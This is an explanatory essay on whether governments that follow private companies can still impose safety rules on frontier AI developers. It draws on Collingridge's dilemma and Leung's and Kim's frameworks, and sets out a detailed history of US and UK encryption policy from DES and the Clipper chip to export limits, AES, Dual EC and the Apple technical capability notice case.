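# When governments follow companies on new technology, and whether they can still impose safety rules on AI developers

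## What it means for a government to follow

Private companies build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive. Still, none of the twenty organizations it credits for that year is a government laboratory.

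Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Governments mostly respond afterwards. Can they still impose safety rules that the companies have to obey? Governments have faced versions of this problem before, with encryption, the internet, passenger spaceflight and cars.

### The terms

A government *follows* when companies or outside researchers decide what to build and release, and public policy responds afterwards. AI is an example. Google had neural networks running on Android phones by 2012, according to Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). Congress did not hold its first hearing devoted solely to AI until November 2016.

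*Ratification* is an official act that adopts or permits what companies already do. It can be a standard, a law copied from company practice or the repeal of a restriction. The US government did this when it relaxed its export limits on encryption after software firms had pushed for years to sell abroad.

A *lever* is something a government can use to change what companies do, such as licensing, purchasing, export control, liability law or access to secret information. NASA's contracts are a lever over rocket companies, few of which could stay in business without government customers. Some levers depend on a *chokepoint*, a scarce input or step that a technology needs and few suppliers control. Chip manufacturing is a chokepoint for AI. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

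A *safety requirement* is a binding duty to reduce the risk of harm, with a penalty for breach. Legal limits on pollution from coal-fired power stations are one example. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own. Google made one in 2018 when it pledged not to develop AI weapons.

*Steering* means changing what companies build, release or refrain from doing, compared with what they would have done anyway. According to estimates in the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, respiratory illness from US coal power killed about 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. The article credits the fall to tighter controls. If that is right, the controls steered the industry. A law can also impose a real safety requirement without steering anyone, at least at first, because it requires what companies already do. Such a law may still matter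 later, if a company wants to stop.

### Paying, building and making the rules

Leading a technology can mean paying for the early research, deciding what to build and sell, or making the rules. A government can lead in one of these roles and follow in another, though people often treat them as one role when they ask whether governments or companies lead.

The US government funded AI for decades before it began to follow companies on the technology. From the 1960s to the 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, provided most of the country's support for the field, and in the early years it asked for very little in return. Allen Newell, one of the researchers it funded, recalled that his group took the money and "did what we thought was right with it." Later, a 1969 law limited Pentagon research money to work with a direct military use, and in 1983 DARPA committed $1 billion over ten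 years to a program with specific military applications. The agency cut back when the results disappointed. In the 2000s, companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft took over the funding and chose which products to develop. According to Leung, the government never built its own research capacity to match theirs.

Governments and companies divided the roles differently in other technologies. In aerospace, the US government paid for the research, bought most of the products and regulated the industry, so it led in all three. In biotechnology, it paid for the science and left the scientists alone, companies turned the results into products, and regulators then decided which products could be planted or used in food. The government designed the early internet, and companies later built their businesses on it. Early funding therefore does not reliably predict who will have power over a technology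 once it is on sale.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known reason to expect governments to act too late comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

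The effects of a new technology are hard to predict because they depend on how people use it, and early on most of those uses do not exist yet. Changing the technology is hard later, when it has become part of the "whole economics and social fabric," as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By then companies have invested in it, workers and customers have arranged their lives around it, and all of them have reasons to resist a change.

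Governments have sometimes regulated safety in time, which the dilemma, read literally, would rule out. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recasts it as a tension between two conditions, knowledge and control, which vary a good deal from one technology to the next. Regulators succeeded late with car exhaust. They let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they acted, but they understood what comes out of an engine, and each further million cars made the case for limits easier to win. They knew less about the risks of nuclear power and civil aviation, since rare accidents in complicated systems defy calculation, but they had much more control. A small number of skilled operators ran the plants and aircraft, and almost everyone agreed that the rules should be strict, so regulators could demand several layers of backup without knowing exactly which one would matter.

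The same article places AI in its most difficult group, with nanotechnology and cloning. All three are loose names for many different activities. A rule based on such a name tends to restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and developers can avoid it with a small technical change.

Frontier AI in 2026 fits that description only in part. Control looks easier than the article implies, because the field has narrowed. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95 models on the 2025 list, and nearly all of the leading labs depend on the same chip foundry. But knowledge has become harder for outsiders to get. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the code used to train them, and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of the data behind them. Collingridge expected knowledge of a technology to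 come with its use, but much of what is learned about AI may stay inside the companies.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and limiting how much a society depends on any one system. Genus and Stirling fairly complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. But most of the remedies are hard for a government that follows to use, because they require influence over design and the companies do the designing.

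### Leung's life cycle

Leung is more hopeful about the late stage. She studies "strategic general purpose technologies", by which she means those with many uses, great economic value and substantial effects on national security. She examines three actors. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from risk. Firms want profit. Researchers, whom she defines as those at universities and non-profit institutions, want to pursue their research.

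The technology passes through three phases. In *emergence and promise*, governments fund basic research that is still too uncertain for private investors. *Commercialization and proliferation* begins when the potential for profit becomes clear. Start-ups form, markets spread across borders, armed forces take an interest and people begin to fear misuse. In *consolidation and contestation*, a few large firms dominate and their conflicts with the state intensify. This phase often begins with a sudden accident or case of misuse, because public alarm gives legislators a reason to act.

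Each actor's position shifts along the way:

| As the technology matures | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | Provides a smaller share | Provide a larger share | Depend on others throughout |
| Capacity to innovate | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Legislation | Uses it more | Face more of it | Face more of it |
| Public concern | Limits the state more | Limits firms more | Gives researchers some influence throughout |

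Her main prediction, in the row on legislation, is that state control grows as a technology matures. Legislators can write a targeted law only once particular products and companies exist, and their fear of foreign rivals or terrorists tends to grow over the same years. In 2019 she predicted that legislation would increasingly constrain AI companies, contrary to the common view that they were too powerful to regulate. She also expected researchers to lose influence and the industry to split between firms willing to sell to the military and firms unwilling to.

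Leung tested the model on the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She found the shift of research money from the state to firms in all three. She acknowledges that her evidence on public concern was weak. Three factors explained most of the exceptions.

One factor in how early a government focuses on security is whether the technology had a military or a civilian origin. Aerospace and cryptography began as defense projects, so governments prioritized security from the start. In biotechnology, the state put economic growth first and turned seriously to risk much later, largely because of fears of bioterrorism. Leung classes AI as civilian in origin.

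A government's influence over companies also depends on whether they need it as a customer. Aerospace companies need government contracts, which gives officials leverage that they never had over biotechnology or encryption companies.

The last is uneven public pressure on firms. Companies with famous consumer brands respond to criticism more often than companies the public has barely heard of, so a government can often find another supplier when one refuses. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and Anduril, a defense start-up, took up work on the project.

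There are reasons to be careful with Leung's central prediction. She drew the model from earlier scholarship and her own intuition, then refined it with the same three histories she used to check it, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. A state can also try harder and still lose. In the cryptography case, officials grew more willing to legislate, but by her own reading the firms appear to have won both of the main fights, over exports and over government access to encrypted data.

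The larger problem for safety is that most of the controls in Leung's histories aim to keep a technology away from foreign adversaries. She expects governments to use export controls on AI, though she doubts they will work well on software. A government could become very good at stopping a company from selling a product in China and still have no rule about whether the product is safe to use at home.

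### Absence from the foundations

Eunji Emily Kim, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (2026) that AI breaks with the older pattern. Federal agencies had defined the internet's protocols before businesses arrived in the early 1990s. In Kim's account, regulation, standards and government purchasing kept working because that foundation stayed public in character. AI companies built their own foundations with their own capital and data. They could see the profits early, so there was no long period in which the state moved first and investors waited.

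On her account, governments therefore lose influence over how companies build the technology and foresight about where it is going. Foresight may be harder to regain, because the labs lack it too. They scale up a model, see what it can do, and adjust. Nuclear power and aerospace were also uncertain, she argues, but officials could tell roughly what they were preparing for.

DARPA's history makes Kim's claim that public institutions had little chance to embed themselves harder to accept. The US government funded AI research for decades. In the early years it chose to ask for almost no say in the work, and the conditions it attached later mainly concerned military usefulness. Private labs developed large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, with private money, so Kim's claim is better supported there.

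She still sees a role for governments, and her example is genetically modified crops. When these reached farms in the 1990s, governments regulated them without trying to match the biotechnology companies' research. They decided which organisms could enter the food supply and on what conditions, how to assess the risks to health and ecosystems, and who had to demonstrate safety before release. For AI, she proposes conditions on its use in public services and critical infrastructure, rules for automated decisions about jobs, credit and benefits, and transparency standards for how labs train and evaluate their models.

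The crop example shows that a state can set terms for a technology without leading its development, but Kim's short essay does not measure how much those terms changed what seed companies chose to develop. The analogy is also incomplete, because a modified seed does its harm, if any, after it leaves the laboratory, so a regulator can intervene before release, while AI can pose a danger during training or testing. Most of Kim's proposals for AI apply at the point of use. Only the transparency standards apply inside the lab, and they would tell officials about such a danger without requiring anyone to remove it.

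### Four questions for each case

Collingridge, Leung and Kim give different reasons why a government might succeed or fail after a late start. Asking the same questions about encryption, the internet, spaceflight, cars and frontier AI makes their histories easier to compare.

- Who set the direction? This means who decided what to build and release, whoever had paid for the early research.
- What did the government want changed? Sometimes officials wanted safer products, sometimes access to data or military advantage, and sometimes nothing at all. A government that never sought a safety rule has not failed to get one.
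- Which levers did it have? A power that exists on paper counts for less if using it would cost the government a supplier it needs.
- What changed? The comparison is with what the companies would have done anyway, which nobody can observe directly. The best available evidence is usually what they were doing before the government acted, and what they went on doing where its rules did not apply.

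## Encryption: standards, escrow and export limits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s governments did nearly all the serious work on it, and in the United States most of that work took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects the US government's communications and also intercepts and reads those of foreign governments. Strong encryption in ordinary products brings these two jobs into conflict, because it helps protect American communications but makes foreign ones harder to read.

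Within about a decade, companies and university researchers were setting the direction of the field. The government spent the next twenty-five years trying to limit what they published, built and sold. It rarely sought safety requirements. Encryption already protects people from theft and spying, and officials mostly wanted products that left messages and data readable by American agencies. The case is therefore better evidence on whether a government that follows companies on a technology can steer them than on whether it can make their products safer.

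### The Data Encryption Standard

A civilian market for encryption appeared when banks began to move money by computer. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to secure transactions from a cash machine, and IBM supplied Lucifer, a system designed by its researcher Horst Feistel. Meanwhile the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set technical standards for federal computers, wanted a single method for protecting the government's unclassified data. It asked for proposals in May 1973, received few, and asked again in August 1974. IBM submitted a design based on Lucifer, and NBS, with the NSA advising, judged it the best proposal.

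A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. An attacker who knows no shortcut can try every possible key until one produces readable text, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so the key's length determines how much computing the attack takes. IBM started with a 64-bit key, the NSA pressed for 48 bits, and they compromised on 56, which allows about 72 million billion keys.

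Academic cryptographers, notably Martin Hellman of Stanford, thought the key was too short. At a workshop in August 1976, NBS officials estimated that a brute-force attack would take 17,000 years on the machines they had. Most participants considered a purpose-built machine instead, and guessed that it would cost $10 million to $12 million and take between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

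Critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the design. A Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), cleared the agency of tampering. The committee found that IBM had invented the method and made the decisions about it, although the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient." Most of the scientists the committee consulted expected a 56-bit key to be more than adequate for at least five to ten years. That estimate was cautious, since nobody publicly broke a message encrypted this way until 1997, although intelligence agencies may have been able to do so earlier.

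Later discoveries supported the committee's conclusion about the trapdoor. Around 1990, academic researchers developed a shortcut attack called differential cryptanalysis and found IBM's design surprisingly resistant to it. One of IBM's designers then disclosed that the company had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The standard resisted shortcut attacks and was weak only against an opponent with enough money to build a very large machine, a description that few fitted better than the NSA in the 1970s.

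The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, became official in July 1977. The government was ratifying IBM's design, but it had first changed the most important number in it, the key length. DES then spread much further than the NSA wanted. In the mid-1980s the agency tried to replace it with secret methods of its own, sealed inside tamper-proof chips that only approved organizations could have. Banks, which had already spent heavily on DES, objected, and the National Bureau of Standards renewed the standard in 1988 over the NSA's opposition. This was a case of Collingridge's dilemma, since the NSA had helped to write the standard but could not replace it once it was widely used.

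### Public-key encryption and the dispute over publication

DES requires both parties to have the same secret key, so one of them has to get it to the other safely before they can communicate. Banks could send the key by courier, but two strangers on a computer network could not.

In November 1976 Hellman and his colleague Whitfield Diffie published a way around this, known as public-key encryption. Each person has two related keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key, which the owner never shares, can decrypt it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working system, RSA. It relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but no efficient method was then known for recovering them from the product. The same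 mathematics lets people sign documents with signatures that others can check but not forge. Secure shopping and banking on the internet grew out of this work.

Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had made the same discoveries earlier. James Ellis described the general idea in 1970, Clifford Cocks found essentially the MIT method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Stanford method soon afterwards. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997. A government can therefore invent a technology and still end up following outsiders, if it keeps the invention secret and they rediscover it.

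The NSA looked for ways to stop the outsiders publishing. One idea within the agency was to use the arms export rules, which covered encryption equipment and technical information about it. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, acted on the idea himself. Giving only his home address, he wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society about to hold a symposium, and warned that presenting the several encryption papers on the program could break the law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) reports that the society went ahead and the government did nothing. Professors presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support them. The Senate committee concluded that nobody at the NSA had told Meyer to write.

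The government also had firmer legal tools, but they worked little better. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions by people outside government. One belonged to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone but federal agents how his device worked. The other was a cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers hoped to sell. Both cases reached the press, and the government had lifted both orders by October. That same year the Justice Department advised the White House that using the arms export rules to restrict private cryptography research was unconstitutional, as Pierce (1984) recounts in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*. The memo was internal and not binding, but it meant that the export rules, the NSA's most threatening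 legal tool, might not survive a court challenge.

The NSA had a little more influence over research through grants. The National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic work, agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals but kept the final decision. In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the results of projects by Adleman and Rivest could damage national security, and offered to discuss funding the projects itself. The foundation funded both. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to that wording and negotiated a milder version for Rivest.

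Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA the same month Meyer wrote his letter, first sought a law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could keep sensitive research secret for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Congress showed no interest. In 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director and asked universities to negotiate. The American Council on Education set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

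Instead, in 1981, it proposed voluntary review. An author would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any change or delay it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. If the author disagreed, a committee of five would review the paper, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author and the journal would remain free to ignore the result. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become a step towards a compulsory one.

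Accounts differ on how far researchers cooperated. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme and had concerns about two, and that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. Pierce judged the scheme a failure, and quoted the journalist James Bamford's remark that its intended participants had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein's figures are the better evidence. Bamford's book came out in 1982, when the scheme was barely a year old, and by Wallerstein's count the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a large share. Some authors may also have been cooperating anyway, since MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

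But cooperation changed little of what researchers published. The most important papers had appeared before the scheme began, and the NSA worried that another "blockbuster" would be published. In 1989, the agency objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox on fast encryption methods. Xerox agreed to withhold it, but someone with a copy posted it on the internet, and the NSA dropped its objection. Wallerstein thought the scheme would be hard to copy in other sciences because it relied on a field of a few dozen people who mostly knew each other and on an agency that understood their work.

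### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s the NSA could not stop researchers from publishing, so the government turned to controlling encryption products. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T recalled the DES version and agreed to rebuild the device around a new government chip in return for the government's promise to buy a large number of them. Blaze (2011), who was then a young cryptographer at AT&T's research laboratory, describes these events in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

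The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. It contained a secret cipher designed by the NSA, Skipjack, with an 80-bit key, so it was much stronger than DES. It also gave the government a way in, through a system called *key escrow*:

1. Each chip has a serial number and its own permanent key. Two federal agencies each hold half of the information needed to reconstruct that key.
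2. When two people make a call, their devices agree on a temporary key for that call alone.
3. Before the conversation starts, each chip transmits a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key. The chip at the other end will not decrypt anything until it has received a valid block.
4. Investigators with legal authority record the call and the block. They remove an outer layer of encryption, using a key common to all Clipper chips, and read the serial number.
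5. They take the serial number to both agencies and combine the two halves. That gives them the chip's permanent key, which unlocks the temporary key, which unlocks the call.

The design had some protections. No agency could decrypt a call alone, and the cipher was stronger against ordinary eavesdroppers than any the government normally let companies export. The scheme was voluntary, and the government offered easier export licenses for products that used it.

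Almost nobody wanted devices with key escrow. Criminals had little reason to buy a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. Buyers would have to pay for special hardware when ordinary computers could increasingly encrypt with software. They would also have to trust a secret cipher and the guardians of a database of keys that many people would be tempted to misuse. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a product that American agencies could open. Of 320 public comments on the proposal, two were favorable. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed it, as did 80 percent of respondents in a 1994 poll. Allied governments were also reluctant to adopt the idea. In 1997 the OECD, an organization made up mostly of rich democracies, declined to endorse key escrow in its cryptography guidelines, despite American pressure.

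Blaze then found that the system did not reliably do its job. The NSA had lent him a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish his findings. He discovered that the receiving chip only weakly checked the block of data meant for investigators. With modest effort, a user could make the chip accept a block that looked valid but was useless to a wiretapper, and so use Skipjack's encryption without the escrow. Blaze wrote up the flaw in April 1994, and the *New York Times* soon reported it.

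The flaw was embarrassing, but it was probably not the main reason Clipper failed. Engineers could have strengthened the check in a later chip, but foreign buyers still would not have trusted it. AT&T was the only company that made a full product based on the system. The Justice Department bought about 9,000 of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each, and all other buyers together bought fewer than 8,000. By late 1995 most people considered Clipper dead.

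Its only lasting effect was to remove AT&T's original DES telephone from the market permanently. The promise of government purchases persuaded AT&T to withdraw the product but did not create a market for the replacement.

### Export limits

Export control was the government's strongest tool for controlling encryption. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the law classed it as a munition, under the same export controls as rocket launchers. Companies needed a State Department license to sell it abroad, and so did anyone who put a free program on the internet for foreigners to download. Philip Zimmermann, who released the free email encryption program PGP in 1991, was under criminal investigation for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

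Under a 1992 deal with the software industry, companies could get fast export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, whose browser popularized the web, made an edition with 128-bit keys for the United States and one with 40-bit keys for the rest of the world.

The difference between 40 and 128 sounds modest and is enormous. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, demonstrated a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and could test about 90 billion DES keys a second. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Dividing by 90 billion gives 12 seconds. Other key lengths, at the same speed, work out like this:

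| Key length | Where it appeared | Longest time to find the key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Software approved for export in the 1990s | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 9 days |
| 80 bits | Clipper | 426,000 years |
| 128 bits | Netscape's American edition | 120 billion billion years |

On average an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, and EFF's machine found its first key in 56 hours. When 40-bit products first came out, they were somewhat safer than the table suggests, because nobody outside an intelligence agency was known to have such a machine. But they were already weak enough that in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from Netscape's export edition in about eight days on borrowed workstations.

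Companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals that faced no such limits. One trade association counted 288 American encryption products and 210 foreign ones. In 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell drafted a bill to exempt most software from the limits, then dropped it after Vice President Al Gore promised an alternative from the administration. The alternative turned out to be another form of escrow, called key recovery. A private company that both sides trusted would keep the spare keys and hand them over when police produced a warrant.

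In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and handed the licensing to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to exporters. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build key recovery into later ones. These terms were better than Clipper's, but industry disliked them for much the same reasons. Customers abroad still did not want products whose keys a third party could recover, and in 1997 leading cryptographers published a long critique of the security risks in any such system. In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery requirement for 56-bit products. By then EFF had built its machine, and a determined private group could break 56-bit encryption in days.

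Daniel Bernstein challenged the export controls in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he would need a license to publish it. A federal judge held the following year that source code, the human-readable text of a program, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on that speech. The Justice Department had reached a similar view about research papers in 1978. The full appeals court soon agreed to rehear Bernstein's case and withdrew the panel's ruling. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

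The new rules, issued in January 2000, let a company export a retail product with keys of any length to almost any country after a single government review. People could publish source code online if they notified the government. Exports to a few countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned.

Several pressures had built up, and it is hard to say which was decisive. More than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to free encryption exports, the courts looked likely to strike down the rules, and foreign companies were already selling strong products. Internet commerce had also made encryption valuable to businesses far beyond the software industry. The government kept the review requirement, so officials could still examine products before American companies sold them abroad.

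### How much the limits delayed

The government eventually lost the fight over encryption exports, as Leung and others often conclude. That conclusion leaves out the years before 2000, when the controls changed the encryption that a great many people used.

Netscape's two editions show the effect of the export rule unusually clearly, because the same company sold the same browser in the same years, and the edition covered by the rule had keys 88 bits shorter. For the second half of the 1990s, most people outside the United States who used an American browser had encryption that an intelligence agency could easily break.

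The export controls also affected Americans, although no law limited what encryption they could use. Many companies sold the weaker version everywhere to avoid the trouble of two product lines. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that export controls had reduced the strength of encryption in many products available in the United States. The FBI acknowledged that the controls may have slowed the spread of encryption in the country. It had warned Congress about unbreakable encryption for years and saw the delay as a benefit, while critics treated the acknowledgment as an admission of harm.

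The length of the delay is harder to estimate. Surveys in the 1990s found that few people used encryption even when they could get it. Computers were slow, the programs were difficult to use, and a patent on RSA, which expired in 2000, made some products more expensive. So strong encryption would have spread gradually under any policy. A delay of roughly five years seems a fair estimate for ordinary web users abroad. The effect on American products seems smaller and is less certain.

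Some of the damage appeared much later. Blaze points out that while engineers were laying the foundations of the web, the people best able to secure it were preoccupied with the fight over encryption. Programmers also left support for the weak export keys in web software long after anyone needed it. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that made modern browsers and servers fall back on those keys. Many popular websites were vulnerable, including some run by the American government. The NSA had wanted a weakness in foreign products during the 1990s, but fifteen years after the export rule ended, criminals could use the remaining weakness against people in any country.

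### Standards after 2000

The government also kept a role in deciding which encryption the world uses. By the late 1990s DES needed a successor, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, formerly NBS) ran an open competition to find one.

In 1997, NIST set the terms of a competition for a new encryption standard. Entries had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and the winner had to be free for anyone to use. Fifteen teams from around the world submitted designs, then spent two years trying to break one another's in papers and at public conferences. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and picked a Belgian design called Rijndael in October 2000. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. The NSA advised NIST, tested how the finalists ran in hardware, and later approved AES for classified information.

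NIST had no power to make private companies adopt AES. It could require federal agencies to use the standard, which guaranteed a large market, but foreign companies with no American government customers adopted it too. They did so because it was free and because they trusted it after experts had tried in public to break it. The US government was no longer the leading source of designs, but it still wrote the requirements that every candidate design had to meet. In the history of encryption, this is the closest a government has come to successfully steering companies toward safety, and it did so largely by giving them something they wanted.

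NIST had had less success when it followed the NSA's wishes. In 1991 it proposed a standard for digital signatures that the NSA had designed, although most of the market preferred RSA. More than 100 companies, associations and individuals sent comments, nearly all critical. NIST adopted the standard in 1994 anyway, and most companies kept using RSA.

The NSA also worked on standards in secret. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, and in 2006 NIST published several recommended ways to generate them, including Dual EC, which the NSA had written. A year later two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose certain constants in Dual EC could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing an NSA program to weaken commercial encryption. One of its aims was to "influence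 policies, standards and specifications for commercial public key technologies." The *New York Times* connected the program to Dual EC, which NIST later withdrew. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

ScienceBlogs' *How the NSA weakened an encryption device* describes an early case involving the TX-1000, a Dutch pocket teletype that at first used DES. The NSA had DES replaced with a method that researchers have since found easy to crack.

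Governments can steer technology covertly, and doing so may have given the NSA more than Clipper could have. But covert influence is of little use to a government that wants safer products, because a hidden weakness has to stay secret to work and companies cannot follow a safety requirement they do not know about. Outsiders can also take over a hidden weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had altered the code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual EC, and the intruders had replaced one of its constants with their own.

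Secrecy also damaged NIST's reputation. AES had spread because people believed NIST ran an honest process, but after 2013 cryptographers began to ask which of its other standards the NSA had influenced.

### Apple, the FBI and Britain

Snowden's leaks gave companies a commercial reason to encrypt more. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones by default in a way that Apple itself could not undo, and Google announced similar plans for Android. James Comey, the director of the FBI, warned that investigators were "going dark." In October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to ask Congress for a law requiring companies to give investigators access to encrypted data.

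That December a married couple, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and police killed them the same day. The FBI had Farook's work iPhone but could not unlock it, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection and others like it. The order relied on a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders to support their work. Apple refused, arguing that such software would endanger everyone who had an iPhone. In March, shortly before a hearing, the FBI announced that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and it dropped the case.

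The dispute therefore ended without a ruling on whether a court can order a company to break its own security. The FBI paid for a way into the phone through a flaw that Apple did not know about, and Apple did not change its design. Officials kept saying they needed a law. In 2017 the FBI claimed that there were more than 7,000 devices it could not open. It admitted the next year that it had counted many of them more than once, which weakened the officials' argument.

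In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a *technical capability notice*, an order to build or keep the ability to help investigators. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that is challenging the notices in court, says the government can use them to demand a back door into encrypted data.

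The British dispute concerns an optional iCloud setting called Advanced Data Protection. Apple normally encrypts iCloud data but keeps the keys in its data centers, so it can hand over the contents in response to a lawful request. If a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, the keys for backups, photos and most other data stay on the user's devices, and Apple can no longer read that data.

The Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025. The notice covered the data of iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to a court document reported by Computer Weekly, though the document was based on facts the court had assumed for the sake of argument. Apple would not build a back door, and in February 2025 it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain.

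In response to the notice, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something China would do. In August 2025 the US government said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. By October there were reports of a new notice. According to EFF (2025), the only change was that it reportedly applied just to British users. Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026.

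For almost two years, British ministers refused to confirm that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that position in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Newspapers had already reported it, often citing government sources, and the judges did not accept that official confirmation would help the country's enemies. They agreed to keep its contents secret and have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful.

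*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who said that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety belong to elected governments and judges, not to "the boardrooms of technology companies."

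Britain has influenced what Apple does, within limits. New British users cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection, so Apple holds the keys to their backups and can give police the contents. People who had already turned it on still had it in late November 2026. Apple has told them they will have to switch it off but has not set a deadline, according to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The setting remains available everywhere else. A country with a large market could make a company withdraw a security feature from its own residents, but when Britain sought access to the data of users elsewhere, the most important objection seems to have come from another government.

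Apple argues that the 2016 act does not allow ministers to regulate the security a company offers its customers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The tribunal expects to hear those arguments in the first half of 2027.

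## The internet: protocols, names and liability

The US government led the early development of the internet and only later began to follow companies. The Defense Department paid for the original network, ARPANET, which linked university computers from 1969, and chose the rules they used to exchange data. In the 1990s officials handed the network to private companies, mostly by choice, and told federal agencies to avoid regulating what the companies built on it. Those companies had billions of users by the time the European Union (EU) imposed broad duties on them.

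### TCP/IP against OSI

A protocol is a set of rules that lets machines exchange data. It specifies how a message begins and ends, how the sender addresses it, and what the receiver does if part of it goes missing. Two machines that follow different protocols need a translator between them. A protocol therefore becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and an established one is hard to replace.

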